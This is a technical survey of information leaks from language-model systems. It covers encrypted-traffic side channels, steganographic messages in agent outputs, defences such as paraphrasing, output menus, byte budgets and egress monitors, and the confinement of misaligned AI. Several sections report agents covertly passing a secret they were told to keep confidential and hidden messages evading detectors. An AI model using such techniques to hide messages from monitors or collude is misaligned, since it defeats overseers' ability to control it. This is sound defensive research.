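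### Timing, total length and shared caches

Timing can reveal information too. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a faster method predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text therefore arrives faster, or in larger groups of tokens, than less predictable text.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstracts of two studies of leaks through encrypted traffic. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. The other study, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of speculative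 decoding. When the model's word choice was more random, the range was 24% to nearly 100%. Guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

McDonald and Bar Or describe two further attacks from 2024. One estimates the number of tokens in a reply from the total time it takes, which can reveal the target language of a translation or the category a model chose in a classification task. The other exploits caches shared by several customers. A service responds faster to a prompt similar to one it has already cached, so an attacker can submit guesses at other customers' prompts and see which get unusually fast responses. Unlike an eavesdropper, this attacker has to send queries to the service.

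Cloudflare responded to the token-length attack in March 2024 by adding text of random length to each streamed message, both for models it hosts and for traffic it relays to other providers. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba send several tokens together, although McDonald and Bar Or think the reason is probably efficiency rather than privacy. Either change prevents an observer from finding the length of each token just by subtracting the packaging from the size of the message.

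### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, without reconstructing any text. They prepared 100 ways of asking about it and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to make every query unique, so that caches wouldn't distort the timings.

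McDonald and Bar Or then trained three types of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies, and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data. A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall and lowers precision, so they scored each classifier by, in effect, averaging its precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here.

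McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their detailed results show 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Most models' scores are still close to perfect. Packet sizes usually mattered much more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%. The Gemini models sent about 18 to 56 tokens at a time, which may have protected them. But Nova Pro sent about one token at a time and scored only 77.5%, so batching alone can't explain these scores.

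### One conversation in 10,000

Almost half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, which would not be true on any real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to an observer looking for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the observer caught only 5% to 20% of the targets. For eight of these, it stayed at 100% when the observer caught half.

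These projections depend on very few false alarms. If r is the recall and f is the share of background conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,340 background questions. If the classifier wrongly flags none of them, the false positive rate f is zero and the projected precision is 100%. If it wrongly flags one, the expected rate is 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 background conversations. At 50% recall, the projected precision then falls to 10.5%, the figure McDonald and Bar Or report for four of the models.

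A true false-alarm rate of about one in 800 could still produce no false alarms in 2,340 questions. That rate would mean roughly 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and a precision below 2% at 20% recall. McDonald and Bar Or repeated the test on five random splits of the data, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the splits reused the same questions.

The projection also assumes that other people's conversations resemble random questions from Quora. Few of those would be about related topics, such as tax fraud, where replies might produce traffic similar to that of the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively. Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), includes a similar caveat but also states that a government agency "could reliably identify" users who ask about sensitive topics, a claim the test is too small to support.

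However, an observer with more training data could do better than in the test. When McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger dataset of 121,111 conversations for GPT-4o, the scores kept rising as they added training data. An observer could also watch the same person for weeks. With 20% recall, someone who asks about the topic in 20 conversations would trigger about four alarms. At one false alarm per 800 conversations, someone who never asks about it would trigger an average of 0.025 alarms in 20 conversations. The observer could clearly tell these two people apart, unless the second often asks about something that produces similar traffic.

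### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually vulnerable and which the defences helped less than most other models:

| Defence | How it works | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
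| Packet injection | Adds dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding result comes from Microsoft's live service, while the researchers simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. The effect of packet injection varied more between models. It reduced the score based on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but had no effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

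A drop of four or five points can matter a lot to an observer searching for a rare topic. The attack scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku with no added defence, yet its projected precision was only 2.3% for an observer trying to catch one target in ten. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its padded service, which seems plausible for mass surveillance but is less reassuring for someone an observer already suspects. If the colleague of the woman with epilepsy only wants to know whether she has asked about seizures, false alarms from thousands of strangers don't matter to him.

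The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. The results for the 28 models predate these changes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is weak evidence that no one had, because someone who only records traffic leaves no trace at the service.

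### Reconstructing whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, surveyed seven common ways to deploy a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Companies that build on another provider's model often can't add padding, because that would require changing the streaming format. The survey describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, but McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August 2025, so some of the survey's observations may predate it.

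In the NetEcho attack, the attacker tries to recover both the user's question and the reply. The attacker first uses the application as an ordinary customer would and records the traffic from many conversations. A language model then drafts a reply that fits the victim's traffic, using the most similar recorded conversations as examples, and another model infers the likely question from that reply.

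In tests on medical and legal applications, NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, and Zhang and colleagues reported a 95% success rate. These figures are hard to interpret because they measure similarity, and a reconstruction counts as successful if its meaning is at least 50% similar to the original. Medical replies have a lot in common, so a reconstruction could name the wrong illness and still count. The researchers' classifiers also identified the topic with about 90% accuracy. That result is easier to interpret, and in a medical application, revealing the topic alone is worrying.

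### Tool calls in an agent's traffic

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they pause to use tools and then receive the results. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) documents these patterns in traffic between users and online agents. When an agent makes an image, for example, a short text description comes first, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for the results and another for the summary. An observer can therefore infer the agent's sequence of tool calls only approximately, which reveals less than the exact sequence in the earlier 15-bit example.

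From encrypted traffic, AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7% accuracy and distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. The agents were probably easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers designed prompts to trigger each agent's main function. If an email-writing agent answered a casual question about health, its traffic would look much more like that of any other chatbot.

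AgentPrint also guesses a person's occupation from the set of agents they use. For simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among its top three guesses 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% across all occupations. With the agent preferences of 49 real participants, it was 69.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Similarly, regular traffic from a diagnostic agent could suggest that its user is ill or is a doctor.

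Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software, analysing contracts or answering medical questions. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and their model about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% when the agents all talked to each other and 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them.

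The researchers then removed every feature based on packet size or the amount of data, leaving only the order and timing of the traffic. The classifier still identified the task 54.0% of the time for teams without a planner and 58.7% for teams with one. If the tasks are equally likely and the errors evenly spread, an accuracy of 54% corresponds to about 0.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, and 86% to 2.3 bits. Padding packets to hide their sizes would therefore still leak substantial information about the task.

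Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to workflow, which is probably only partly right. Long replies take longer to stream, so timing also reveals length, which is a clue to the task. The signal also depends on how the team is organised. A classifier was right 83% of the time when trained and tested on the same type of team, but 52% of the time when trained on one type and tested on the other.

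The study also tested ordinary conversations with ten models. Patterns in how the replies arrived revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the model. An eavesdropper might use this information to choose a decoder for attacks such as the one by Fairoze and colleagues.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, asked whether a company could audit its employees' agents without reading private content. The ANT dataset contains traffic from 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, matched to logs of what the agent was doing at each moment. The logs show why some tool calls are more visible than others. When the coding agent Claude Code searches the web, the model's provider runs the search, so almost all the traffic goes to the provider as usual. When it fetches a particular page, the user's computer looks up the site's address and downloads the page.

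The researchers tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The best one identified a run's scenario, from five broad options, 72.7% of the time, while always guessing the most common scenario would be right about a third of the time. For sorting individual steps, such as searching or writing code, into 47 groups, the best accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 25% for always answering "search". Most of the correct answers were for common steps.

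ANT also shows that some malicious activity is hard to detect from traffic. All 13 methods were at least 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labeling every run harmless would also be about 90% accurate. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website, which involves unusual connections, but never detected an agent writing malicious code, which produces traffic similar to that of ordinary programming.

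| Study | What the observer infers | Options | Best accuracy | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentPrint | Which agent is in use | 50 | 87% | 2% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues, all features | Kind of task | 10 | 86% | 10% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues, no sizes | Kind of task | 10 | 59% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, ANT | Scenario | 5 | 73% | 33% |
| Li and colleagues, ANT | Individual step | 47 | 46% | 25% |

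### Models that run on the user's own computer

Running the model locally removes the traffic between the user and the provider, but other programs on the same computer may still be able to extract information. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detokenization Leaks* that one program can partly reconstruct a local model's replies from traces that the model's software leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The program needs no special privileges, but the attacker must first get it onto the computer and let it learn what traces that particular installation leaves.

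In controlled tests with Phi-3-mini, a small open model, the attack recovered the meaning of a reply's opening segment 61.6% of the time. On a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the success rate fell to 30.1%, partly because the timing was less regular. A newer processor also reduced the rate, from 57.5% on an older laptop to 38.4%.

Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original, and its judgments could be too lenient. One original reply began with the statement that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share some symptoms. The judge accepted a reconstruction that replaced the two illnesses with "cyanobacteria and fungi", which should count as a failure if the concern is a leaked diagnosis.

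Restarting the model's software forces the attacker to relearn the traces. Turning off the processor feature that lets two programs share a core blocks this version of the attack, but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%.

### From laboratory captures to a real network

All these leaks are side channels rather than covert channels. The observer has no cooperating sender, so they must first collect similar traffic to learn its patterns. Collecting it from a public chatbot takes little more than a subscription, but collecting it from a company's private agent is harder. An update to the model or its streaming format could also make the observer's training data obsolete. These experiments don't show how well the defences would work against a model that deliberately varied its timing to send a message.

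Laboratory conditions also make the observer's job easier. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer knows where each interaction starts and ends and that every task belongs to one of the ten kinds in the training data. They ran all the models on their own server, although their paper's title includes the word "cloud". Part of ANT's traffic also comes from controlled local environments, and its creators warn that the timing may differ from real use. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from commercial services, but with one question at a time.

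An observer on a real network may struggle to recognise an AI agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that agents often connect through delivery networks shared by many unrelated websites, or through relays with uninformative names. On a test computer, the study compared agents with similar programs that connected to services without AI. Two detection rules based only on which processes were running and what connections they made wrongly flagged all of the similar programs as agents. These rules did not use detailed packet sizes, so the result doesn't show that traffic fingerprints would also fail. But it suggests that tests containing only AI traffic leave out the difficult step of distinguishing agents from other programs.

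The laboratory results may underestimate the risk in one respect. The experiments with ANT and those by Pouryousef and colleagues withheld internet addresses from the classifiers to test what traffic patterns alone reveal. A real observer can often see which sites an agent contacts. If the woman's assistant fetches a page from an epilepsy clinic, her internet provider may learn the clinic's name from the address lookup, without analysing packet sizes.

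## Trials of rewriting, filtering and limits on output

Padding can disguise the size of an agent's packets, but not what its messages contain. To limit leaks through message content, a defender can act only on the messages a detector flags, or treat every message as suspect. Acting only on flagged messages leaves most honest replies unchanged, but any hidden message the detector misses also goes out unchanged. Treating every message avoids that problem but alters honest replies too.

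### Rewriting every answer or only the suspicious ones

Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared the two approaches on the same texts in *StegoGuard-LM*. They had two small open models write answers on ten conversational and technical topics, then hid messages in the answers with three encodings. One used the model's choice of each token, one swapped synonyms, and one added invisible characters. All three encodings worked on 104 of the answers. The defence consisted of a detector and a rewriter, a small language model told to change the wording but keep the meaning. A separate scanner found and removed invisible characters.

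The detector scores each answer, and the defender chooses how high a score triggers a rewrite. Dimgba and Williams tried a strict threshold, meant to flag about 1% of clean answers, and a more sensitive one that balanced missed messages against false alarms. Each figure below is out of 104, and "stopped" means the receiver could not recover the complete message.

| | Treat everything | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
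|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter was the same in every column, but it stopped only one synonym message in the last column because the strict detector almost never triggered it.

A low false-alarm limit makes sense when nearly all traffic is honest. If one answer in 10,000 hides something, the sensitive detector would cause about 3,400 needless rewrites for every hidden message, and the strict one about 100. But the strict detector caught one synonym message in 104 and also flagged one clean answer in 104, so for this encoding an alarm didn't help tell hidden messages from clean answers. The detector looks better when judged by how it ranks answers. Given a clean answer and one with a synonym message,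 it scored the second as more suspicious 73% of the time, but most synonym messages still fell below the strict threshold.

The token-choice messages were the bigger failure when measured in bits. A synonym message held one to four bits, while a token-choice message held one bit per token, or at least 56 bits. The 103 synonym messages that got past the strict detector therefore held at most 412 bits in total, and the 53 token-choice messages held more than 2,900.

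A receiver who can't recover the whole message may still learn part of it. This seems not to have happened in the token-choice case, because the bits the decoder returned after rewriting were right about half the time, as guesses would be. However, Dimgba and Williams used only one decoder for each encoding, and a different one might recover more.

The range of encodings was also narrow. The detector had trained on the same encodings it had to find, though with examples on other topics. Some token-choice answers contained misspellings and stray punctuation that a person might notice. All the encodings changed the distribution of messages, unlike the perfectly secure systems in steganography theory. The result of 103 out of 104 is good evidence that rewriting breaks a fragile code, but it doesn't show how well rewriting would work against an unknown one. When the sender could switch between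 two encodings after a failure, somewhat more got through, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is unclear how much the rewriting harmed the clean answers. In a follow-up with 48 of them, the defence rewrote 16, which scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. But the same model did the rewriting and the scoring, and no person checked whether the facts were still right.

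### What paraphrasing leaves behind

Suppose the assistant of the woman with epilepsy writes to her colleague, "I'd suggest the 9:15 train," and a rewriter changes this to "The train at 9:15 looks like the best option." An accurate rewrite has to keep the recommendation. If the assistant recommends the train only because of the diagnosis, the colleague learns as much from the rewritten sentence as from the original.

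Let S be the secret, C the content of a message and W its wording. The chain rule for mutual information splits the leak into two parts:

I(S; C, W) = I(S; C) + I(S; W | C)

The information a message leaks has two parts, what the content reveals and what the wording adds for someone who already knows the content. A perfect paraphraser would choose new wording from the content alone, which would remove the second part but leave the first unchanged. Suppose an assistant recommends the train whenever the file lists epilepsy and a hire car whenever it doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, the content leaks 1 bit however often someone rephrases it.

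Whoever writes the paraphraser's instructions partly decides what counts as content and what counts as wording. In one prompt, Anwar and colleagues instruct the paraphraser to replace all the vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation but preserve every fact, nuance and tone. A model that fully followed this prompt would keep the negative tone that gave away the likely decision in their loan summaries.

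Real paraphrasers also read the original wording and may carry some of it over. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a paraphraser on pairs of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The first agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep that finding confidential while writing updates about a public report. The second had to choose a connection to block. Over 60 rounds, the pairs learned to pass the finding through the updates, and the second agent ended up choosing correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

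When another agent rewrote the final updates, accuracy fell to 45%. If the errors were spread evenly across the three wrong answers, each update carried 0.14 bits, down from about 1.9.

Rewriting was much less effective when it was in place from the first round. All three pairs tested this way learned to communicate despite it, finishing at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update. Three pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that trials of rewriting should give agents time to adapt, which tests on prewritten messages don't do.

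The rewriter also changed facts. In one case, it changed available logs into logs under active review. By Dineen and colleagues' judgment, the original update stuck to the report and the rewrite kept its facts in only 28 of 160 cases. Rewriting still reduced the second agent's correct answers in those cases from 28 to 12, so it did not work merely by garbling the updates.

In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that messages carried by the content of a model's reasoning often remained readable after ordinary paraphrasing. Telling the rewriter what to remove stopped many more of these messages, but a defender who doesn't know the code can't give that instruction.

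Light editing is an even weaker defence. In an experiment in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a model was trained to hide messages in its replies. A receiver who used only the later part of a reply still got about 96% of the bits right, so changing the opening would not have been enough to block the message.

### Limits on the number of possible messages

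If the signal is in a choice, a defender can allow fewer choices. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, derives the limit for a gate between a model and the outside world. Suppose the gate has a list of D permitted messages. It passes on the one that the model's output corresponds to, or nothing if there is no match. An observer sees one of D + 1 outcomes, counting silence, so each output can reveal at most

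log₂(D + 1) bits

With seven permitted messages, the limit is 3 bits. Like the limit on sequences of tool calls, it holds for any model and any code. Pandey and colleagues' canonical task interface is a gate of this kind with 16 permitted texts.

The gate in Metere's own system checks only the type of action that a tool call requests, such as reading a file or opening a network connection, against the list. If the type is on the list, the call goes ahead with its arguments. Ten permitted types give about 3.5 bits, but the arguments can carry far more. Metere also acknowledges that the system's guarantee doesn't cover plain messages to the user. To get the full benefit of the limit, a designer has to fix the whole message in advance, including the arguments.

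Agents can use most of the capacity of a small menu of outputs. In another of Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the first agent could only pick one of four ready-made summaries of the same public report. None of the summaries stated the secret, and a choice among four can convey at most 2 bits. After 24 rounds of practice, the second agent identified which of four values was the secret with 95% accuracy. The choice therefore conveyed about 1.6 bits, again assuming the errors were spread evenly across the wrong values.

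### A budget for what an agent has read

Many tasks need free text, which allows too many possible messages for the limit to be of much use. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, propose a byte budget, a limit based on how much secret data the agent has read. L3M is software that runs agents and controls their access to files, networks and each other. The paper's appendix gives a design for the byte budget, but the version of L3M they built doesn't include it.

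For each kind of private data, such as payroll records, the software would keep running totals of how many bytes of that data the agent has read and how many bytes of any kind it has sent since it started reading them. The leak can't be larger than the smaller total. If an agent reads 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests, any of the 100 bytes it sent might depend on the secret, but together they leak at most 64 bytes of it.

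The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let S be the secret, A everything the agent holds after reading, and O everything it sends. The chain rule gives two ways to write what A and O together reveal about S:

I(S; A) + I(S; O | A) = I(S; O) + I(S; A | O)

If the secret can affect the output only by way of A, then O reveals nothing more about S to someone who already knows A, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. So

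I(S; O) ≤ I(S; A)

The same reasoning applies one step earlier. The secret can affect A only through the n bytes that the agent read, and n bytes can carry at most 8n bits, so I(S; A) ≤ 8n. The output is m bytes long and can't carry more than 8m bits. Both limits hold at once:

I(S; O) ≤ 8 × min(n, m) bits

With n = 64 and m = 100, this gives 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The minimum has to be taken after adding up the requests. Taking it for each request separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is true but less useful.

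The proof fails if the secret can reach the agent by an unmetered route. The software must therefore count every file the agent reads, every page it fetches, every tool result, every message from another agent, and every stored file it reads back later. In the design, data from an unlabelled source counts as private. The agent's basic instructions and list of tools are not counted, on the assumption that they contain no secrets. Some routes are easy to overlook, such as an error message that appears only for certain patients, or the length of a file. A secret that the model memorised in training would also go uncounted.

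The limit from reading covers every kind of output, including the timing of messages, while the limit from sending covers only what the software counts. Timing falls under the reading limit because, like any other output, it can depend on the secret only through what the agent holds. Eisenach and colleagues point out that messages must have a fixed length, since otherwise the length is a signal too. They also note that a designer must count or rule out signals in the number and timing of messages.

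A budget of 64 bytes would stop an agent from copying out a customer database, but it would still leave room for a diagnosis or even four 128-bit keys. For small secrets, the design combines the budget with a fixed list of options. One of the woman's agents, which has never seen her medical file, could look up eight travel plans. A second agent, which has read the file but has no network access, would reply with the number of a plan. That reply reveals at most 3 bits, however much of the file the second agent has read, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether she has epilepsy.

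The L3M paper also describes a menu for incoming information, similar to the restricted output types in FIDES. The agent that reads an untrusted web page may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so a prompt injection on the page has at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence per question, provided timing and failures reveal nothing more.

### Measuring what gets through a filter

A middle course between rewriting and a fixed menu is to strip out as many known hiding places as possible and measure what remains. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for the text, images and audio an agent sends. The monitor passes text through up to ten stages, which remove invisible characters, standardise spacing and word choice, block credentials, and control when messages leave. It also removes colour differences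 and sounds that people can't perceive. Approved programs can sign the images and audio they make, and signed files skip this treatment, so an attacker who takes over an approved program can get files past the monitor.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 encoders, each with a matching decoder. An encoder hides random bits in a message, the monitor treats the message, and the decoder tries to read the bits back. If X is a hidden bit and Y is what the decoder returns, the remaining capacity is the mutual information I(X;Y), estimated from many bits. Chance matches in a finite test push this estimate slightly above zero even if nothing gets through. The test therefore applies the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts

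(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where r and c are the numbers of different values that X and Y take, and N is the number of bits tested. For 1,000 bits that can each be 0 or 1, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

With every stage enforced, the measured capacity was zero for 14 of the 15 encoders. The exception hid data in an image's average brightness, which the monitor can't remove without ruining the picture. The monitor instead rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to 3 bits per image.

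By default, the monitor enforces only the stages that are unlikely to damage an honest message, and the others log what they find. In this mode it removed 60.2% of the text capacity on average. Four of the text encodings got through completely, although the log recorded every attempt.

A measured capacity of zero means that one decoder recovered nothing from one encoding. If M is the message after treatment, Y depends on X only through M, and the data-processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;M). The measurement is therefore a lower limit on what the message reveals, so a better decoder might find more. An unknown encoding might also use a feature of the message that no stage changes. The stage that standardises word choice, for example, works from a finite set of rules. The assistant could also signal through its choice of a train over a hire car, which is not among the 15 encodings and would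 presumably pass through every stage.

Metere presents the 15 encoders as a starting set for others to extend, and notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The limits for menus and byte budgets, by contrast, come from counting, so they hold even for encodings that nobody has thought of, as long as the count leaves nothing out.

The monitor also has an optional stage in which a language model rewrites each message from scratch. Metere left this stage out of the benchmark because its output varies from run to run, but argues that it must be stronger than the fixed rules. That is plausible for signals in wording, given how well unconditional rewriting worked in StegoGuard-LM, but the monitor's own tests provide no evidence for it.

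### Costs in usefulness and delay

The benchmark for Metere's monitor covers only hidden messages, so it doesn't show how often full enforcement would damage honest ones. Metere expects some damage, such as to long blocks of code, formatted tables and attached data files. He recommends watching the logs for a while before enforcing the riskier stages.

Closing the timing channel delays messages. When the monitor only rounded the times at which messages left, about a fifth of the timing channel stayed open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it in the test, but at one release per minute, a reply that was ready in five seconds could wait for most of a minute. That delay is tolerable for email but irritating in a conversation.

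Rewriting with a language model adds another model call to every message, and the rewriter itself might obey a prompt injection in the text. Dimgba and Williams did not measure the added delay or computation, so their trial can't show how much either would increase if a system rewrote everything instead of the third of clean answers that the sensitive detector flagged.

The closest available measure of how much strict limits hinder agents comes from tests of L3M without the byte budget. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents with a general command tool solved 41.7% with three attempts at each. Agents restricted to tools whose effects L3M could undo or confine in advance solved 27.0%. In a separate comparison, a second model reviewed each command before it ran. This made no clear difference to the success rate but added a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed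 command and raised the number of model calls by about 85%.

A byte budget would have its own drawbacks, which nobody has measured. Once an agent reached its limit, the software would have to stop it from reading more private data or sending anything further. An assistant that had to read a long medical file to answer one question might use up its allowance on that file alone.

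## What the evidence implies for containing a misaligned model

Menus and byte budgets limit how much any model can leak, but how much protection they give depends on the model. A model that leaks by accident reveals whatever its usual behavior happens to expose. A misaligned model, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of the people running it, could choose which fact to release and to whom, so the same few bits could do much more damage.

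### The AI confinement problem

Lampson posed the problem of confining an untrusted program. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, extended it to AI systems that might be far more intelligent than their guards. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed keeping such a system in a simulated world from which no information escapes. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for making this confinement more secure, which he hoped would delay any harm while people benefited from the system.

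The protocol allows only "safe questions", which have a restricted set of answers and which a person could have answered without the AI. In one example, a scientist has two equally promising cancer cures and needs about three years to test each. The AI names the one to test first, a one-bit answer that leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. But a misaligned system could do harm through the answer itself. If it always named the wrong cure, the scientist would find the right one a year and a half later, on average, than by tossing a coin.

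*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines a similar design by Toby Ord, in which the AI can only answer yes-or-no questions and its operators reset it after every answer. The chapter concludes that such a system could in principle smuggle out a dangerous message. It is unclear whether it could do so in practice, partly because it would have to hide that its answers were dishonest.

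Stricter confinement makes the system less useful. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) discusses Chalmers's point that a completely contained machine can't help with any real problem if everything about the real world is classified. Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports that researchers generally believe confinement can't last, and quotes Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless".

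The survey also cites a proof by Alfonseca and others that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. This gives only limited support for pessimism about containment, because the proof covers arbitrary programs. A defender who restricts a model to a fixed set of messages can limit what information gets out without predicting the model's behavior.

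### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt accepts that a defender can limit how many bits get out, but argues that this doesn't limit the harm. The argument has five steps:

1. Some capacity remains. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model should behave, and most tasks have many acceptable outputs, so a customer can't check that each output is exactly the right one.
2. The sender and the receiver can both work out what would be worth communicating. An ordinary billing program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score rather than any other part of her file, but an agent might.
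3. The data contain a short fact that would do a lot of damage, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.
4. Shared knowledge of the world tells both parties which fact this is, so the sender doesn't use up any capacity saying what the message is about. Game theorists call an obvious choice of this kind a Schelling point.
5. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may take a single bit.

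Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that parts of this are familiar. Researchers on information flow already measure leaks by what an attacker gains from them, but in their models the analyst decides in advance what the attacker values. Here, the agents can pick whichever fact has the greatest effect, using shared knowledge that their overseer may lack.

According to the paper, a cap on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

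- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

The entropy condition seems too lenient. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false, a channel that carries half a bit in total meets the condition but can still let the receiver guess the fact correctly 89% of the time. Schroeder de Witt also writes that limiting harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the fact, which is a better standard.

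Rare facts make even the lenient version hard to meet. The one-in-a-hundred diagnosis in the earlier example has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a cap of 0.03 bits per message would allow more than that to leak by the third message.

### What the sender and receiver must share

Besides agreeing on the most damaging fact, the two parties need to agree on which output means yes, and the receiver has to see that output and know that it might be a signal. General knowledge of the world helps much less with these other requirements than with agreeing on the fact.

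Current models often fail at this stage, as they did in Shirnin and Kudelya's guessing game, but Dineen and colleagues' pairs of agents improved a great deal with practice. Schroeder de Witt similarly cites preliminary work suggesting that coordination depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge.

The argument is therefore strongest for copies of one model that work together for a long time, and weakest for an agent and a stranger who meet once. The colleague of the woman with epilepsy would probably not notice a signal that her assistant invented for him. An attacker who plants a prompt injection doesn't have this problem, because he can use the injection to instruct the agent what to send and how.

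### When one bit is enough

It isn't quite true that capacity puts no limit on harm. Suppose the receiver chooses an action a and gains g(a, s) if the secret is s, where the gain is never negative. Without any message, the receiver's best expected gain is

V = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) g(a, s)

Now suppose a message y, which can take k different values, arrives first. The best expected gain becomes

Σᵧ maxₐ Σₛ p(s, y) g(a, s) ≤ k × V

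The inequality holds because p(s, y) is never larger than p(s), so each of the k terms is at most V. A one-bit message can therefore at most double the receiver's expected gain. For example, a yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of guessing a PIN.

This limit fails if a wrong action hurts the receiver, because some gains are then negative. For example, a blackmailer might profit from exposing a real diagnosis but go to prison for making one up. With only a 1% suspicion, the blackmailer does nothing and the woman comes to no harm. One reliable bit would be enough to make the threat worthwhile, and the harm would then rise from zero, which no multiplier can account for.

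One bit of leaked information is enough to cause harm when the receiver has an action ready and is holding back only because it is uncertain, but not when the harm depends on details the receiver doesn't have, such as a password or a product's design.

### Why bulk theft still needs volume

The best reply to the strategic argument is that many valuable secrets are large. Schroeder de Witt agrees that capacity limits often work as intended when the harm is spread across many bits.

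A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most important example. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. The agent in the earlier example could reveal at most 15 bits per run through its sequence of tools. At that rate:

| Secret | Size in bits | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 |
| An encryption key | 128 | 9 |
| A one-megabyte file | 8 million | About 530,000 |
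| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | About 530 billion |

If each run takes a minute, one agent would need about a million years to send the weights, and a million agents working at once would need about a year.

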